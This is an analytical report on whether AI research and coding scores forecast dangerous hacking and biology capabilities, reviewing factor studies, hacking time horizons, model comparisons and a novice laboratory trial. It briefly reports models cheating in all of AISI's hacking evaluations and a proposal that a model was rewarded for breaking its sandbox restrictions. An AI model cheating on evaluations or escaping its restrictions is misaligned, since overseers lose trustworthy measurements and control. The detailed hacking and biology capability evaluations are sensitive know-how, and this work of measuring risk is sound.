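Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the trend from the scores of 19 models on five older tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. Release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each test. Zhu did the same for 12 newer benchmarks, using factor analysis, a relative of principal component analysis that sets aside whatever is peculiar to a single test. Kearns corrected for model size instead of date, in data on open models. (Zhu's paper quotes the result.)

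| Study | Data | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 5 tests, 19 models | First component's share of variance | 90% | 77% |
| Krakauer | 4 tests, 22 models | First component's share of variance | 93% | 81% |
| Zhu | 12 tests, 96 model settings | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Open models | Mean correlation between questions or tests | 0.64 | 0.48 |

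Most of the agreement remains in every row. In Krakauer's five tests, the mean correlation after the correction was 0.71. He compares this with 0.82 before the correction, but that figure may not be for the same five tests, since it is also his average for a wider set of eight. By the formula above, five tests whose first component explains 90% of the variance should correlate at about 0.87. All ten pairs of tests remained positively correlated after the correction, and the weakest correlation, between school arithmetic and graduate-level science, was 0.47.

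Zhu's result is less certain than it looks. The 95% interval for the drop runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, and many of the 96 rows repeat the same models at different effort settings. With one row per model, the first factor starts at 90% and falls by 24 points.

A correlation of 0.71 would help a forecaster to a limited extent. If a model's research score is two standard deviations above its trend, the best guess for the other score is 1.4 standard deviations above its trend, and the typical error is about 30% smaller than with the trend alone. With a correlation of 0.48, the best guess is about one standard deviation above trend, and the typical error is only 12% smaller.

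Zhu also ran a test closer to forecasting. He hid each of four benchmarks of paid or practical work in turn and tried to predict models' scores on it. Release date and scale explained 46% of the variance, a simple average of the other 11 benchmarks explained 77%, and three factors explained 81%. Some statistical methods reversed the small advantage of three factors over the average. But both predicted scores much better than date and scale did, and that comparison matters more for predictive validity. However, all the scores come from one snapshot of a leaderboard in July 2026, and filling in a score that a model already has is easier than forecasting what next year's model will do.

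### Where the factor studies agree

The largest of the 2026 studies is by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, who analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures, among them a single general ability and a separate ability for each benchmark. The structure they preferred combines both:

P(correct) = σ(*a* · *g* + *c* · *s* − *d*)

σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI, *g* is the model's general ability, *s* is its extra ability on that benchmark, and *d* is related to the question's difficulty. The weights *a* and *c* set how much each kind of ability counts.

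General ability rose reliably with model size. The component of ability specific to following instructions did not, and depended almost entirely on how developers had tuned the model. Some of the tuning that improved it was associated with worse reasoning about stories. Because developers can sharply improve an ability like this without making the model much better at anything else, a general score may miss the improvement.

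Hardy and colleagues, Krakauer and Zhu all find a strong general factor with weaker structure beneath it. So does *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), where one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. These results are not fully independent, because some of the studies share data sources. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* and Zhu both use scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Hardy and colleagues and Kearns both use the Open LLM Leaderboard, where many entries are altered copies of a few base models.

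They differ more on the structure beneath the general factor. Krakauer thinks this structure has been growing. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those released in the next six months, and 64% among those released after that, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But the 64% figure comes from four models, and saturation could produce the same fall, since the gaps between models that all score near the top are mostly noise. In Zhu's larger and newer sample, the first component still explains 79% of the variance, although that sample is not limited to one period.

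Early warning depends on the very best models, and their ordering is also less reliable than the general pattern. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by general ability, about 90% of the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from its top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

None of this explains why the general factor exists. Burnham proposed two possible explanations, the "deep" world and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, developers can only raise a single underlying ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, each ability has to be improved separately, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things.

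AI has at times resembled each of them. AlphaGo played go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary text, and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Abilities in coding and biology could rise together because they have a common cause or because a company happens to invest in both. The correlation is the same either way until the company changes its priorities. Suppose its models have been gaining 10 points a year in each field, and coding then jumps by 20. If there is a common cause, biology should jump too. If not, the company may have moved people and computing power from biology to coding, in which case biology will slow down. A forecaster who relied on the old correlation would wrongly expect biology to speed up.

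In the contingent world, AI research scores give the least warning of dangers that nobody trains for. No developer wants its model to be good at making pathogens, so a rise in those scores would be weak evidence that this ability had risen too. The ability could still rise as a side effect of related work, such as training a model to help with drug discovery. Knowing which products companies are training for, and which dangerous tasks need the same skills, would therefore give better early warning than following the pace of AI research.

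Burnham takes the second component as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks developers' spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though they might spend the money even if training in one field helped in others. A better test would be a benchmark of something unusual that no developer had trained for. If scores on it followed the general factor, that would favour the deep world. Outsiders would find it hard to identify such a benchmark, however, because they don't know what the models were trained on.

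### Whether the recent speed-up was general

If abilities in different fields rise for a common reason, they should also speed up together, so a change of pace offers another test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, which sets unusual machine learning problems. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the earlier data, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, and checked how well each curve predicted the results of models released over the next six months.

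Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate lines fitted these best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted it best.

Epoch AI cautions that the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successful attempts) because a program can check the answers. Fields where answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much. The ECI and the mathematics index also share some benchmarks, so their results are not independent evidence of a speed-up.

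The exception, WeirdML, is a test of machine learning, so even measurements of AI research did not all move together. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not trained for those conditions. This fits the contingent world, but the evidence is thin because WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a change of slope.

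### What training experiments add

Correlations across finished models don't show why abilities in different fields rise together. An experimenter can train a model in one field and then test it in another to observe directly how the training affects the second ability.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes such an experiment with Kimi K2.7 Code, a coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks, the model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. One benchmark has 20 software projects that last several hours, longer than anything in the training, and the model completed five of them, up from one. The researchers conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and had learned how to finish work. That skill is as useful for hacking as for programming,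 but it would help less with a danger that models cannot yet pose because they lack the knowledge.

Transfer between more distant fields is uneven. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers trained models on mathematics, coding, general reasoning or the database language SQL, and calculated each model's guaranteed minimum accuracy in the other three. Training on mathematics raised this minimum in all three, by as much as 25.9 points for general reasoning, but training on SQL lowered it by 4 points for mathematics.

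*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) finds that gains transfer unevenly between tasks that a program can check and open-ended ones. Small models trained on ordinary chat requests, with a second model grading their answers, improved at mathematics and coding almost as much as models trained on mathematics. Training with an automatic checker improved open-ended answers only up to a plateau, whatever the training tasks. Most AI research benchmarks have answers that a program can check, while persuasion is open-ended, so gains on those benchmarks may carry over poorly to persuasion. The experiments used single answers from models far smaller than frontier models.

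Public accounts conflict on whether Anthropic trained Claude Mythos, the model that prompted the question, on security tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that it did not, but *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an openly speculative essay, suggests that direct training on cyberattacks explains the model's hacking ability.

In the experiments, training on one field helps in some other fields but not all, so the link between abilities is neither purely contingent nor purely deep. An old idea from psychology, that different tasks draw on overlapping sets of smaller skills, fits these results better. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Krakauer recounts a long dispute over whether this overlap or a single general intelligence is the cause. If overlap also explains the pattern in AI, the value of an AI research score as a warning depends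 on which smaller skills a dangerous activity shares with AI research. Hacking shares many, including writing code, finding faults and sticking with a long task, but handling living cells shares few.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

Nearly all of the correlations above come from tests of ordinary skills. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate index for hacking. The separate indices can show a sudden jump in one field, but not whether that field has advanced faster than another over the long run, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the hacking trend, and Anthropic's own index had put it about five months ahead in general ability. Comparing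 departures from trend gives the right kind of evidence, but this comparison covers only one model.

*Safetywashing* (2024) measures hazards more directly, with a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. Models with more general capability answered considerably more questions correctly in all three fields. (The paper reports a negative correlation because it reverses the scores, counting wrong answers as safer.) Accuracy also rose with the computing power used in training, so the shared-trend problem applies here too, with computing power in place of the date.

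Tests of general scientific knowledge may also overstate risk. *FUSE* (2026) includes a bank of 3,773 questions on biology and chemistry, most of them general science. Models scored up to 16.8 points lower on a subset chosen to be more specific, which the researchers take as a sign that general proficiency overstates operational knowledge of hazards. The gap differed between models, so a forecaster could not correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

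The risk from a model also depends on what it chooses to do, and even an accurate measure of capability is little guide to that. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose harmful actions when they have the means, finds a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its safety.

No published study appears to correlate AI research scores with hazard scores after removing the trend. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) comes close. It applies one forecasting method to RE-Bench, a hacking benchmark called Cybench and a coding benchmark, but it forecasts each separately and doesn't test whether RE-Bench scores would have improved the Cybench forecast. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tracks frontier models on simplified AI research tasks, hacking, and chemistry and biology.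 A direct test needs results for the same models in all of these fields.

The main obstacle would be the small number of models. The 2025 forecasts had RE-Bench scores for only eight. With that few, a correlation that remains after removing the trend must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a study could easily miss a link as strong as the 0.71 among Krakauer's ordinary tests. A study would need about 14 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.71, and about 33 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.48. Evaluators could run older models through both kinds of test instead of waiting for that many new releases.

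## Whether gains in coding and AI research came before gains in hacking

Hacking is the danger with the most data for such a comparison. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Lyptus Research, an AI safety research group, have both estimated time horizons for hacking, which can be compared with METR's time horizons for software.

### Time horizons for hacking

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. Some involve attacking websites, and others involve working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. The task lengths come from timing security experts on more than a third of the tasks and from experts' estimates for the rest. AISI then calculated each model's hacking horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, which is a stricter standard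 than the 50% METR normally uses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a hacking horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that hacking horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Over a year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which followed in April, were both well above even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

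The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The measurements are weaker for long tasks because only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human completion times for those. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the test could not measure the upper limit of its abilities. In July, AISI also reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

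The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarises the Lyptus study, which used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. Lyptus found that offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. For comparison, AISI used METR's data to calculate a recent doubling time for software, also at 80% reliability.

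| Field and evaluator | Doubling time since 2019 | More recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, METR | About 7 months | 4.2 months (since late 2024) |
| Hacking, Lyptus | 9.8 months | 5.7 months (since 2024) |
| Hacking, AISI | No estimate | 4.7 months (since late 2024) |

Progress became about 1.7 times as fast in both METR's software data and Lyptus's hacking data, in roughly the same period. The software figure of 4.2 months is also within the range that AISI gets for hacking when it leaves out one model at a time. Some agreement is expected because METR's tasks include some cybersecurity. Even so, the two abilities seem to have sped up together, with neither clearly first.

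However, researchers may have noticed the change in software sooner. Kwa and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that the software trend might have sped up in 2024. In November, AISI still estimated a doubling time of eight months for hacking. Assuming that hacking would keep pace with the faster software trend would have produced a better forecast than relying on that estimate. This is the best case for using coding as an early warning of hacking, because the abilities rose together but the evidence about coding came first. However, it is only one case and is clear only in hindsight.

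The comparison is harder to update. Kinniment and colleagues put the software doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, but by late that month AISI had not published a newer doubling time for hacking on its blog.

### A false lead

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks and about 3 hours on Lyptus's hacking tasks. It is tempting to convert this gap into a lead:

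lead = doubling time × log₂(software horizon / hacking horizon)

The software horizon is four times as long as the hacking horizon, or two doublings. If horizons double every 4.5 months, hacking appears to be nine months behind. A government might then treat each new software result as nine months' warning of an equal result in hacking.

But both figures describe the same model, so anyone who could give it a 12-hour software task could give it a 3-hour hacking task the same day. The nine-month lead depends on the assumption that an hour of software work is as hard for a model as an hour of hacking, and there is no reason to expect this. METR's human times come from people new to a project. If the hacking experts were more familiar with their kind of task, and so worked four times as fast, that difference could account for the entire lead. The limits on how much text the models could process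 also differ. The Decoder reports that raising the limit fivefold lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's hacking horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, equivalent to nearly eight months of progress at this rate.

The same problem affects an earlier study, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), which applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks and found much shorter horizons than METR had found for software. Peters later agreed that his estimates of how long the tasks take people could account for a significant part of the difference. Comparing AISI's horizons, which are at 80% reliability, with METR's usual ones, which are at 50%, would introduce another error. Horizons at 50% are five times as long, which alone would add about ten months to software's apparent lead over hacking.

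A change in how fast horizons grow is better evidence of a lead than a gap in their length, because the change has a date. Suppose software horizons start doubling faster in January. If hacking horizons do the same in October, software led by nine months. If both change in January, neither led, even if hacking horizons remain a quarter as long. Multiplying all the human task times in one field by four would change the gap but not the dates when growth sped up.

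By this standard, software had no clear lead over hacking in the speed-up around late 2024, although new models are released too far apart to rule out a lead of a few months. In April 2026, hacking changed more sharply. Mythos Preview was far above AISI's hacking trend, but including it in METR's software data shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. METR's tasks may have been too easy to measure the full gain, but these figures don't show software jumping first.

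### How large the jump was

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. On Anthropic's general index, Mythos Preview was five months ahead of trend, which is well inside its interval for hacking. Its jump in hacking may therefore have been no larger than its jump in general capability.

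Most of these benchmarks test exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a way to take control of a program. An attacker also has to find the flaw, and Epoch AI is less sure how much Mythos Preview improved on that. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, so the rise may partly reflect people looking harder. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

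How sudden the jump looks also depends on whether one counts steps or completed attacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test named The Last Ones, in which models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, about 40% more than the 16 Opus 4.6 completed, but it was also the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

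A model that succeeds at each step of a 32-step attack 90% of the time will complete the whole attack in about 3% of attempts. If it succeeds at each step 98% of the time, it will complete about 52%. A steady improvement in reliability can therefore cause a sudden rise in successful attacks. A forecaster who follows coding scores could predict the improvement correctly and still fail to anticipate the rise in successful attacks. In practice, some steps are much harder than others, so real models get stuck at particular points.

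AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports an even sharper change. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated network, with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards against hacking switched off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The result shows that hacking ability has advanced rapidly since April, but not how much of that advance a coding score would have predicted.

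### Whether anyone saw it coming

It is unclear whether anyone used coding or AI research scores to forecast the April jump in hacking. Epoch AI and AISI both compared Mythos Preview with earlier hacking results, which shows how surprising the jump was to people who followed hacking. Neither tested whether research scores would have made it less surprising.

The official figures from two months earlier gave little warning. AISI's February trend, based on direct tests of hacking, was too low, and Anthropic had judged progress relatively steady in a report that month based on measures of AI research capability. A company that relied on either measure alone would have been surprised.

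Mythos Preview was five months ahead of trend in general ability. Assuming the same lead in hacking would have given a forecast close to Epoch AI's seven months. But the general score could not be measured until the model existed, and by then Anthropic could test the model's hacking ability directly. Such a score can suggest which tests to run first, but it gives at most a few weeks' notice.

Anthropic's code output rose before the jump in hacking, but it was after the jump that the company declared it had met its AI research threshold. Gains in AI research therefore came before, at the same time as or after gains in hacking, depending on the measure. Code output, which rose first, was the least specific measure, since no one could have predicted from it which ability would jump or when.

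### General skill or targeted training

Whether coding scores can give better warning next time depends on what caused the jump. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* attributes the model's hacking skills to training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously, and reports that Anthropic did no security training. The breadth of the improvement fits this account, since Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos Preview reports a striking leap over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, most of them unrelated to hacking. If Anthropic is right, a large gain in coding is a reason to expect a large gain in hacking, even if nobody intends it.

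Beren Millidge, who works on training language models, disagrees in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*. He suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on cyberattacks, though he has no inside information. His main evidence is that the gains were largest in hacking, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas. In his view, training a bigger model on more text brings broad but modest gains, and a much larger gain in one ability usually means that the developer has trained for it.

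He also argues that hacking is almost ideal for this kind of training, because there is a vast amount of software to practise on and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one. Anthropic already had the tools for training models on long programming tasks. It had also been testing its models' hacking ability for safety reasons, and could have turned those tests into training exercises with little extra work.

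The uneven gains are weaker evidence than they appear, because hacking scores can rise abruptly when a model becomes slightly more reliable, as in the 32-step example. But Anthropic's statement is also narrower than it sounds, because ordinary programming training may include finding bugs and deliberately crashing programs, which are the first stages of many attacks. A company could leave out everything labelled as security and still give its model much relevant practice. *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's sandboxes?* proposes a third explanation, that training rewarded the model for breaking its restrictions, though one reply argues that the model's programming skill largely explains its hacking ability.

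Millidge also thinks that skill in software engineering had brought models to the point where they could learn hacking through reinforcement learning. A model that never succeeds at a task has nothing to learn from in this kind of training. In 10,000 attempts, a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries will have about ten successes, while one that succeeds once in ten million will almost certainly have none. If Millidge is right, a high coding score would be a warning that a developer could train a capable hacking model quickly. How long that takes would depend on the developer's decisions, which coding scores don't measure.

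### A model kept away from hacking tasks

The best evidence on the cause comes from Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company intentionally avoided training it on hacking tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8. Opus 5 still matched Claude Mythos 5, the company's strongest hacking model at the time, in general ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 gives it an AECI score of 162.1, compared with 161.3 for Mythos 5, a difference well within the margin of error.

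The two models were also about equal at AI research. Opus 5 made one program run 449 times faster, compared with 431 times for Mythos 5. Opus 5 was better at speeding up the training of a language model and somewhat worse at writing a compiler. If AI research scores were enough to predict hacking ability, the two models should also have been about equal at hacking.

| Hacking test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap that Opus 5 closed |
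|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: programs in which the model caused at least a memory-related crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: programs it took full control of | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

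The last column divides the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 by the difference between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. In OSS-Fuzz, a model has to find an unknown flaw in open-source software and then exploit it. Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but gained full control of far fewer programs. In the Firefox test, which gives the model crashes to build on, Opus 5 produced about six times as many working exploits as Opus 4.8 but only 59% as many as Mythos 5.

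This result gives some support to both explanations. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 shows that general gains can greatly raise hacking ability, even when a company tries not to train for it. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 shows that two models with the same general score can differ widely in how well they write exploits. Targeted training is a plausible reason for that gap, but Opus and Mythos are also different classes of model and may differ in size and in much of their other training. The comparison also involves Mythos 5, whereas the original dispute is about Mythos Preview.

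The gap was smaller in tests of complete attacks. Anthropic reproduces AISI's finding that an early version of Opus 5 was similarly capable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview at attacking small, weakly defended networks. Opus 5 completed one test, The Last Ones, in 8 of 10 attempts. In a harder version with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. These networks have weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Attackers can often exploit such weaknesses with patience and general competence, so success in these tests may depend less on writing difficult exploits.

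An AI research score's value as a warning therefore seems to depend on the hacking skill in question. The score would have predicted Opus 5's ability to find flaws almost exactly and its ability to attack weak networks fairly well, but it would have greatly overestimated the model's ability to write exploits.

Developers can also deliberately weaken the link between research ability and hacking ability. ITPro reports that Anthropic tried to reduce the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. If more companies do this with the models they release, research scores will increasingly overstate how well public models can hack. A company could also train a restricted model for hacking, as Millidge suspects Anthropic did, and the scores of its public models would understate how far hacking had advanced.

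### What would separate the two explanations

A training experiment would give the clearest answer. A company could make two copies of a partly trained model and give both the same further training in coding, but add security tasks for only one. If both copies became about equally good at writing exploits, general skill would be enough for that. If only the copy given security tasks improved sharply, Millidge would be largely right. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 approximate this experiment, but they did not share a starting point.

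Existing records might settle part of the question with less work. Companies save versions of a model as training proceeds, and AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview. The later one completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. If coding and AI research scores rose just as sharply between the same two versions, that would suggest a general cause, and if they barely moved, that would suggest a cause specific to hacking. A list of the training tasks used between the two versions would help identify that specific cause.

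Millidge also predicted that models with openly available weights, which anyone can download and modify, will match Mythos Preview's hacking ability by about April 2027, because the main obstacle is building the right training tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The strongest of them, GLM-5.2, matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. AISI cautions that the narrower gap does not show whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

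Even if they do, both explanations could account for it, since open models are also improving in general. By contrast, an open model that matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits but remained well behind it in coding and AI research would show that targeted training can produce a dangerous hacking model without a high research score. Anyone watching only research scores would have had no warning of that model.

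## Whether the signal extends to biology and persuasion

An AI system can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself, but making a biological weapon takes physical work in a laboratory, and persuasion depends on people changing their minds. AI research scores could therefore predict what a model knows about biology, or how well it argues, and still be a poor guide to the danger it poses in either area.

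### Biology on paper

Models overtook people with relevant PhDs on AISI's written biology questions in early 2024. AISI uses private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions in biology and in chemistry, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. The PhD holders score 38% on the biology set, and by December 2025 the best models scored up to about 61%. On questions about why a biology experiment has gone wrong, experts score 44% and the best models about 83%.

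AI also helps people write better laboratory instructions. AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol (step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure) for a virology task. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for people with a frontier model as for people with only the internet.

### The novice laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such help carries over to a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Everyone first had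 four hours of training in how to use AI.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The main outcome was completing the three middle tasks.

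| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.76 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

On the main outcome, the number of successes in the two groups differed by one. Experts and superforecasters surveyed for a companion study had predicted that 27% of novices would succeed with AI and 12% without it, so they overestimated both the success rates and how much AI would help.

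The other results suggest that AI gave some help. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In a statistical model that pools all five tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished the harder tasks.

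Those low completion rates also mean the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and a trial of this size would detect that change only 36% of the time. The result is good evidence against the very large effect the written tests might lead us to expect, but weak evidence that AI made no difference.

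Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a model's mistakes and know what to ask next, while novices often cannot. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

The trial means that a forecaster has to rely on two correlations, one between AI research scores and written biology scores, and another between written biology scores and practical help. Suppose the first is 0.7 and the second 0.5, and that nothing else connects research ability with practical help. The correlation between research scores and practical help would then be 0.35, and using the research scores would reduce the typical forecasting error by only about 6%.

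Participants in the trial got access to GPT-5 only on day 28, and the best public models of November 2026 can complete far longer tasks. Participants also used ordinary chat products, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture. Skilled users with specialised tools might gain much more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. AISI reports that novices in its internal studies have completed hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it gives no success rate for people working without one.

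### Anthropic's biology thresholds

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the CB-2 conclusion "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, with some uncertainty, and about Mythos 5.2 in November.

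*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account of the exercise behind the November decision. Participants used the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Of the 32, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model often relied on literature that was only loosely relevant, and overestimated how new its ideas were.

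Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but he wants Anthropic to explain what result would have met it. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' current failings, and is not convinced that this kind of exercise would detect such a sudden improvement in advance. The figures partly support this doubt. The estimated time saved nearly doubled while feasibility stayed low, so anyone extrapolating from the exercise would have to guess which of the two matters more. If poor judgement is keeping feasibility low, a single improvement in judgement could raise it abruptly.

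The system card for Mythos 5.2 did not treat the model as crossing the AI research threshold either, a decision Mowshowitz disputes. The day after releasing the model, Anthropic declared that threshold met. So the company has now met its AI research threshold without meeting CB-2. This is consistent with AI research ability giving early warning of help with new weapons, but also with the two being unrelated.

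The lower biology threshold is more informative. Anthropic was already treating Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model in June, five months before it declared the AI research threshold met. Anyone relying on that declaration to warn them that a model could help with known weapons would have been at least five months late. This supports Karnofsky's choice to keep separate tripwires for weapons.

AI research scores could still help decide when to test. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's September judgement depended heavily on exercises with people, and that the newest automated CB-2 test it identifies dated from May. Exercises with people are slow, so a jump in AI research scores would be a reason to bring the next one forward. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* proposes warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on which bottlenecks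 a model removes. These levels would give forecasters several outcomes to predict instead of a single yes or no.

Even a perfect forecast of a model's abilities would not show who can use them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

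### A test for biology

No published study appears to use AI research scores to predict written or laboratory biology results. The smallest useful study would need no volunteers, because AISI could use its existing scores on AI research tasks and written biology. It would remove the time trend from both sets of scores and check whether models that are unusually good at one are also unusually good at the other. As with hacking, this would take roughly 14 to 33 models, depending on the strength of the link. AISI has studied more than 30 systems, though it may not have run both kinds of test on all of them.

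A laboratory study would cost far more. Researchers could take two models released at about the same time, with similar scores on written biology tests but very different AI research scores, and randomly assign novices to use one or the other. Growing cells is the best task because about half of people manage it without AI. The study would need about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the trial (55% against 69%). The two models would differ in other ways too, so researchers would have to repeat the study with other pairs before attributing any difference in results to research ability.

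### AI against expert persuaders

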